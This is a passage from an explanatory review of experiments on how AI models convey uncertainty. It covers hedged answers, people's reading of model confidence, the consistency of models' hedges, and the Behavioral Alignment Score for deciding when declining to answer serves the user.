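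An average of 52% also gives little information about how much readers differ. They may all have been undecided about "pretty sure", or half may have taken it as a recommendation and half as a warning.

### Answers that begin with "I'm not sure"

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether hedges make people more careful. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three groups also saw a fictional AI search engine's answers, only four of which were right.

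One of these groups saw no hedges. Another saw a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me" before half the answers, and the third saw an impersonal version, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so the hedges gave no information about which answers were right.

| | Agreed with the AI answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
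| Half with an impersonal hedge | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| Half with "I'm not sure" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Hedging with "I'm not sure" lowered people's agreement with the system's answers by 6 percentage points and raised their own accuracy by 9. An exploratory analysis suggests that accuracy rose because people accepted fewer wrong answers. People who saw the hedge were also less willing to use the system again.

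The impersonal hedge had smaller effects that were not statistically significant, but this doesn't prove that a hedge has to be in the first person to have an effect. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. Within the impersonal group, people agreed with significantly fewer of the hedged answers (71%) than of the others (85%).

Random hedges helped partly because people could look for answers elsewhere. In the "I'm not sure" group, people searched the internet themselves for an estimated 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. The AI answers were also unusually bad, so extra doubt was rarely misplaced.

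Random hedges could do harm when the system is more accurate. Suppose they make people 10 percentage points less likely to accept any answer to a yes-or-no question, right or wrong. If the system is right half the time, the gains and losses in people's accuracy cancel out. If it is right 90% of the time, people lose 9 points of accuracy by rejecting right answers and gain only 1 by rejecting wrong ones. Hedging mainly on wrong answers would avoid most of this loss, but that requires a way to identify which answers are doubtful.

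### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

Some of that knowledge is in the token probabilities, which a chatbot's users don't see. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of it reaches them. The researchers showed 301 people answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o had given to multiple-choice and trivia questions. Each person read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

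In the first experiment, 122 people saw the explanations that the models normally give and estimated how likely the models' answers were to be right. The area under the ROC curve measures how well such estimates separate right answers from wrong ones, and guessing scores 0.5. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the people's estimates scored about 0.6. On the multiple-choice questions, people also greatly overestimated how often the answers were right.

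The choice of questions probably made this overconfidence look worse. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the models' whole range of confidence, and the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. People used to more accurate chatbots could reasonably have started with higher expectations. Those expectations can't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

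The second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations for another 179 people. They were more confident when the explanation said "I am somewhat sure" than when it said "I am not sure", and more confident still when it said "I am sure", so they understood the hedges. Long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, also made people more confident than short ones of 24 to 34 words. But people who read long explanations were no better at recognising right answers than people who read only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is B".

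Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a chatbot whose wording matched its internal confidence. They kept only the judgements of answers whose phrasing fit the model's confidence, whether low, medium or high. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The participants never used such a chatbot, so they had no chance to learn to trust its hedges.

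On the multiple-choice questions, people also had to give their own answers, and matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make those answers more accurate. Most participants had no specialist knowledge. When they rejected a model's answer, their own choice was right 33% of the time, and the model's was right 39% of the time. Kim's participants could search the internet for a better answer when they doubted the model's, which may be why hedges helped them.

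### Whether a model's hedges match its own confidence

Matching words to confidence is harder if the model chooses the words itself. Earlier researchers compared models' hedges with the way people read them and found a poor match. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, set a weaker standard, which was that a model use each hedge consistently. Readers could then learn what the model means by "perhaps", even if people use the word differently.

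One study tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. It measured a model's confidence in a sentence as the share of the model's repeated answers that did not contradict that sentence. It defined the meaning of a hedge, such as "perhaps", as the model's average confidence in the sentences where it uses that hedge. If that average is 0.8 for "perhaps" on trivia questions but 0.5 on medical ones, the word has no fixed meaning in that model's answers.

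The hedges' meanings were fairly stable within one set of questions. An average taken from some of the questions differed from the model's confidence on others by 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When the researchers applied that average to a different set, the error was 0.12 to 0.29. Different hedges also had similar meanings, so a reader could learn little from which one the model used.

The models did seem to rank their hedges consistently. But Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases, and for most models the ranking was much less stable without it. The last two columns show the average rank correlation between sets of questions, where 1 would mean the same order in every set:

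| Model | Error, same set | Error, different set | Ranking with unhedged sentences | Ranking of hedges alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

For most of these models, a hedge conveys some information, but "probably" and "possibly" may not differ reliably in meaning. Larger models used hedges more consistently but did not distinguish better between them. Telling the models that they were good at judging their own uncertainty made the hedges even closer in meaning, although this prompt is known to bring the models' wording closer to human usage.

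The test doesn't measure whether the answers were true. If a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, an unhedged sentence fully matches its confidence but misleads the reader.

### The case for numbers and the case for words

People often prefer uncertainty expressed in words, and Kim and colleagues note that even experts misread numbers and graphs. Words also fit easily into a chatbot's answer. But the model may use "likely" inconsistently, and readers disagree about what it means. Someone deciding whether to spray a tree or take a medicine needs to know whether the chance is above a certain threshold, and they may not be able to judge that from the word "likely".

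Numbers look equally exact whether or not anyone has checked them. A sepsis score of 60 looks like a 60% risk, even in a hospital where the actual risk at that score is much lower. Pictures can mislead in the same way. In the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, the computer drew each bus's arrival time from the same distribution that the dots showed, so the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. If the dots had been too close together, riders who trusted them would have missed more buses than the dots implied.

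Replacing an inaccurate number with a word keeps the error and makes it harder to detect. A hospital that turned a score of 60 into "likely" would still overstate the risk, but staff couldn't compare "likely" with a frequency until someone defined it. The results from the climate reports favour giving both the word and the number, as in "likely (60% to 75%)". If nobody has compared a score with outcomes, its designer has no basis for choosing a percentage or a word, and could show a ranking instead.

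### When a refusal serves the user better

A model can also decline to answer. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, show how to calculate when declining is better for the user. They use the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for grading tests, in which a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points. Here t is the lowest chance of being right at which the user would still want the answer.

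Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. A quiz player with a threshold of 0.2 gains 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5 points on average by accepting it. A nurse checking a dose might have a threshold of 0.95. Accepting the answer would then give 0.6 − 0.4 × 19 = −7 points on average, so the nurse is better off without it.

The Behavioral Alignment Score, or BAS, averages the payoff over every threshold from 0 to 1, assuming that users accept an answer whenever the stated confidence s reaches their own threshold. The penalties for a wrong answer add up to

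∫₀ˢ t/(1 − t) dt = −s − ln(1 − s)

so a right answer scores s and a wrong one scores s + ln(1 − s). A wrong answer with 60% confidence scores −0.32, and one with 99% confidence scores −3.62.

If the true chance of being right is p and the stated confidence is s, the expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s), which is highest when s equals p. For the answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an average of 0.23, stating 30% gives 0.16, and stating 95% gives −0.25. Always refusing gives zero, so across users with all these thresholds, an underconfident answer is still better than refusing, but a badly overconfident one can be worse.

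Wu and colleagues tested twelve models, most of which have since been overtaken by newer ones. All twelve scored above zero on medical multiple-choice questions but below zero on SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions, where scores ranged from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to −3.86 for GPT-4o mini. Users who acted on the models' stated confidence on SimpleQA would have done better, on average, without any answers.

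Expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, can miss such differences. Llama 3.3 and a medium-sized Mistral model had almost the same error on SimpleQA, 0.681 and 0.688, but their BAS scores were −2.97 and −1.26. Llama was more often nearly certain when it was wrong. The drawback of this sensitivity, according to *Confidence Reasoning Graphs (2026)*, is that a single wrong answer with near-certain confidence can dominate the whole BAS score.

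Asking Llama for three possible answers with a probability for each raised its score to −0.25. Recalibration raised it to 0.02, which is hardly better than always refusing. Llama answered 19.4% of the questions correctly, and a model with the same accuracy that stated 19.4% every time would also score 0.02. After recalibration, the probabilities no longer misled users, but they gave almost no information about which answers to accept.

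*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested whether models could apply the threshold themselves by telling them about increasingly severe penalties for wrong answers. Their stated confidence stayed about the same, as it should, but they did not abstain when the penalties made answering not worth the risk. On two sets of very difficult questions, their average payoff fell below zero.

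Even if a model abstains correctly, the right threshold depends on who is using it. A threshold of 0.95 protects the nurse, but it withholds an answer that the quiz player could use. If the model gives a calibrated number instead, each of them can decide whether to use the answer. A refusal is more useful than a number if the number is inflated, or if the user is likely to ignore it and has a better source.

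None of these calculations involved real users. Kim's experiment comes closest to showing what people do without an answer. The group that saw no AI answers was right more often than the group that saw them without hedges. It also spent about half a minute less on each question, and almost everyone searched the internet. But the AI answers were right only half the time, and the group that saw no AI answers never saw a refusal either. People who ask a chatbot and get no answer might turn to a less cautious chatbot instead of a reliable source.

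### A message for one estimate

The grower from the first section could receive the following message about a tree. The numbers are invented.

> This tree has a 20% chance of having blight and an 80% chance of being healthy. Of the 500 earlier trees whose leaves looked most like this one's, 100 had blight. Last year the system gave 400 trees a chance of about 20%, and 92 of them (23%) had blight. This tree's variety is rare among the earlier trees, so the 20% could be far off, and it would be best to inspect the tree before you decide.

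Spraying pays above a 10% chance of blight, so the gap between 20% and last year's 23% makes no difference to the decision, and it could easily be due to chance. The last line matters more, because the true chance for this variety could be below 10%. The experimental support for each part varies:

| Part of the message | Experimental support |
|---|---|
| The number, with the chance of the opposite outcome | Good for weather. Probabilities improved decisions about salting roads, and people misread rain forecasts less often when these included the chance of no rain. |
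| The past cases behind it | Partial. Counts help people combine probabilities, but the experiment with doctors did not test them as background to a finished estimate. |
| The track record | Indirect. Bus riders made better decisions after seeing outcomes one at a time, but they did not see a summary of past forecasts. |
| Whether this tree resembles the past cases | Indirect. "I'm not sure" led people to check other sources, but those hedges gave no reason for the doubt. |

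The message may also be too long. It has about as many words as the long explanations that raised people's confidence without helping them recognise right answers. The extra detail might make a grower trust the 20% more, even though the last line is a reason to trust it less. A designer could test this by showing some growers the whole message and others only its first and last lines, then comparing how many in each group inspect the tree.
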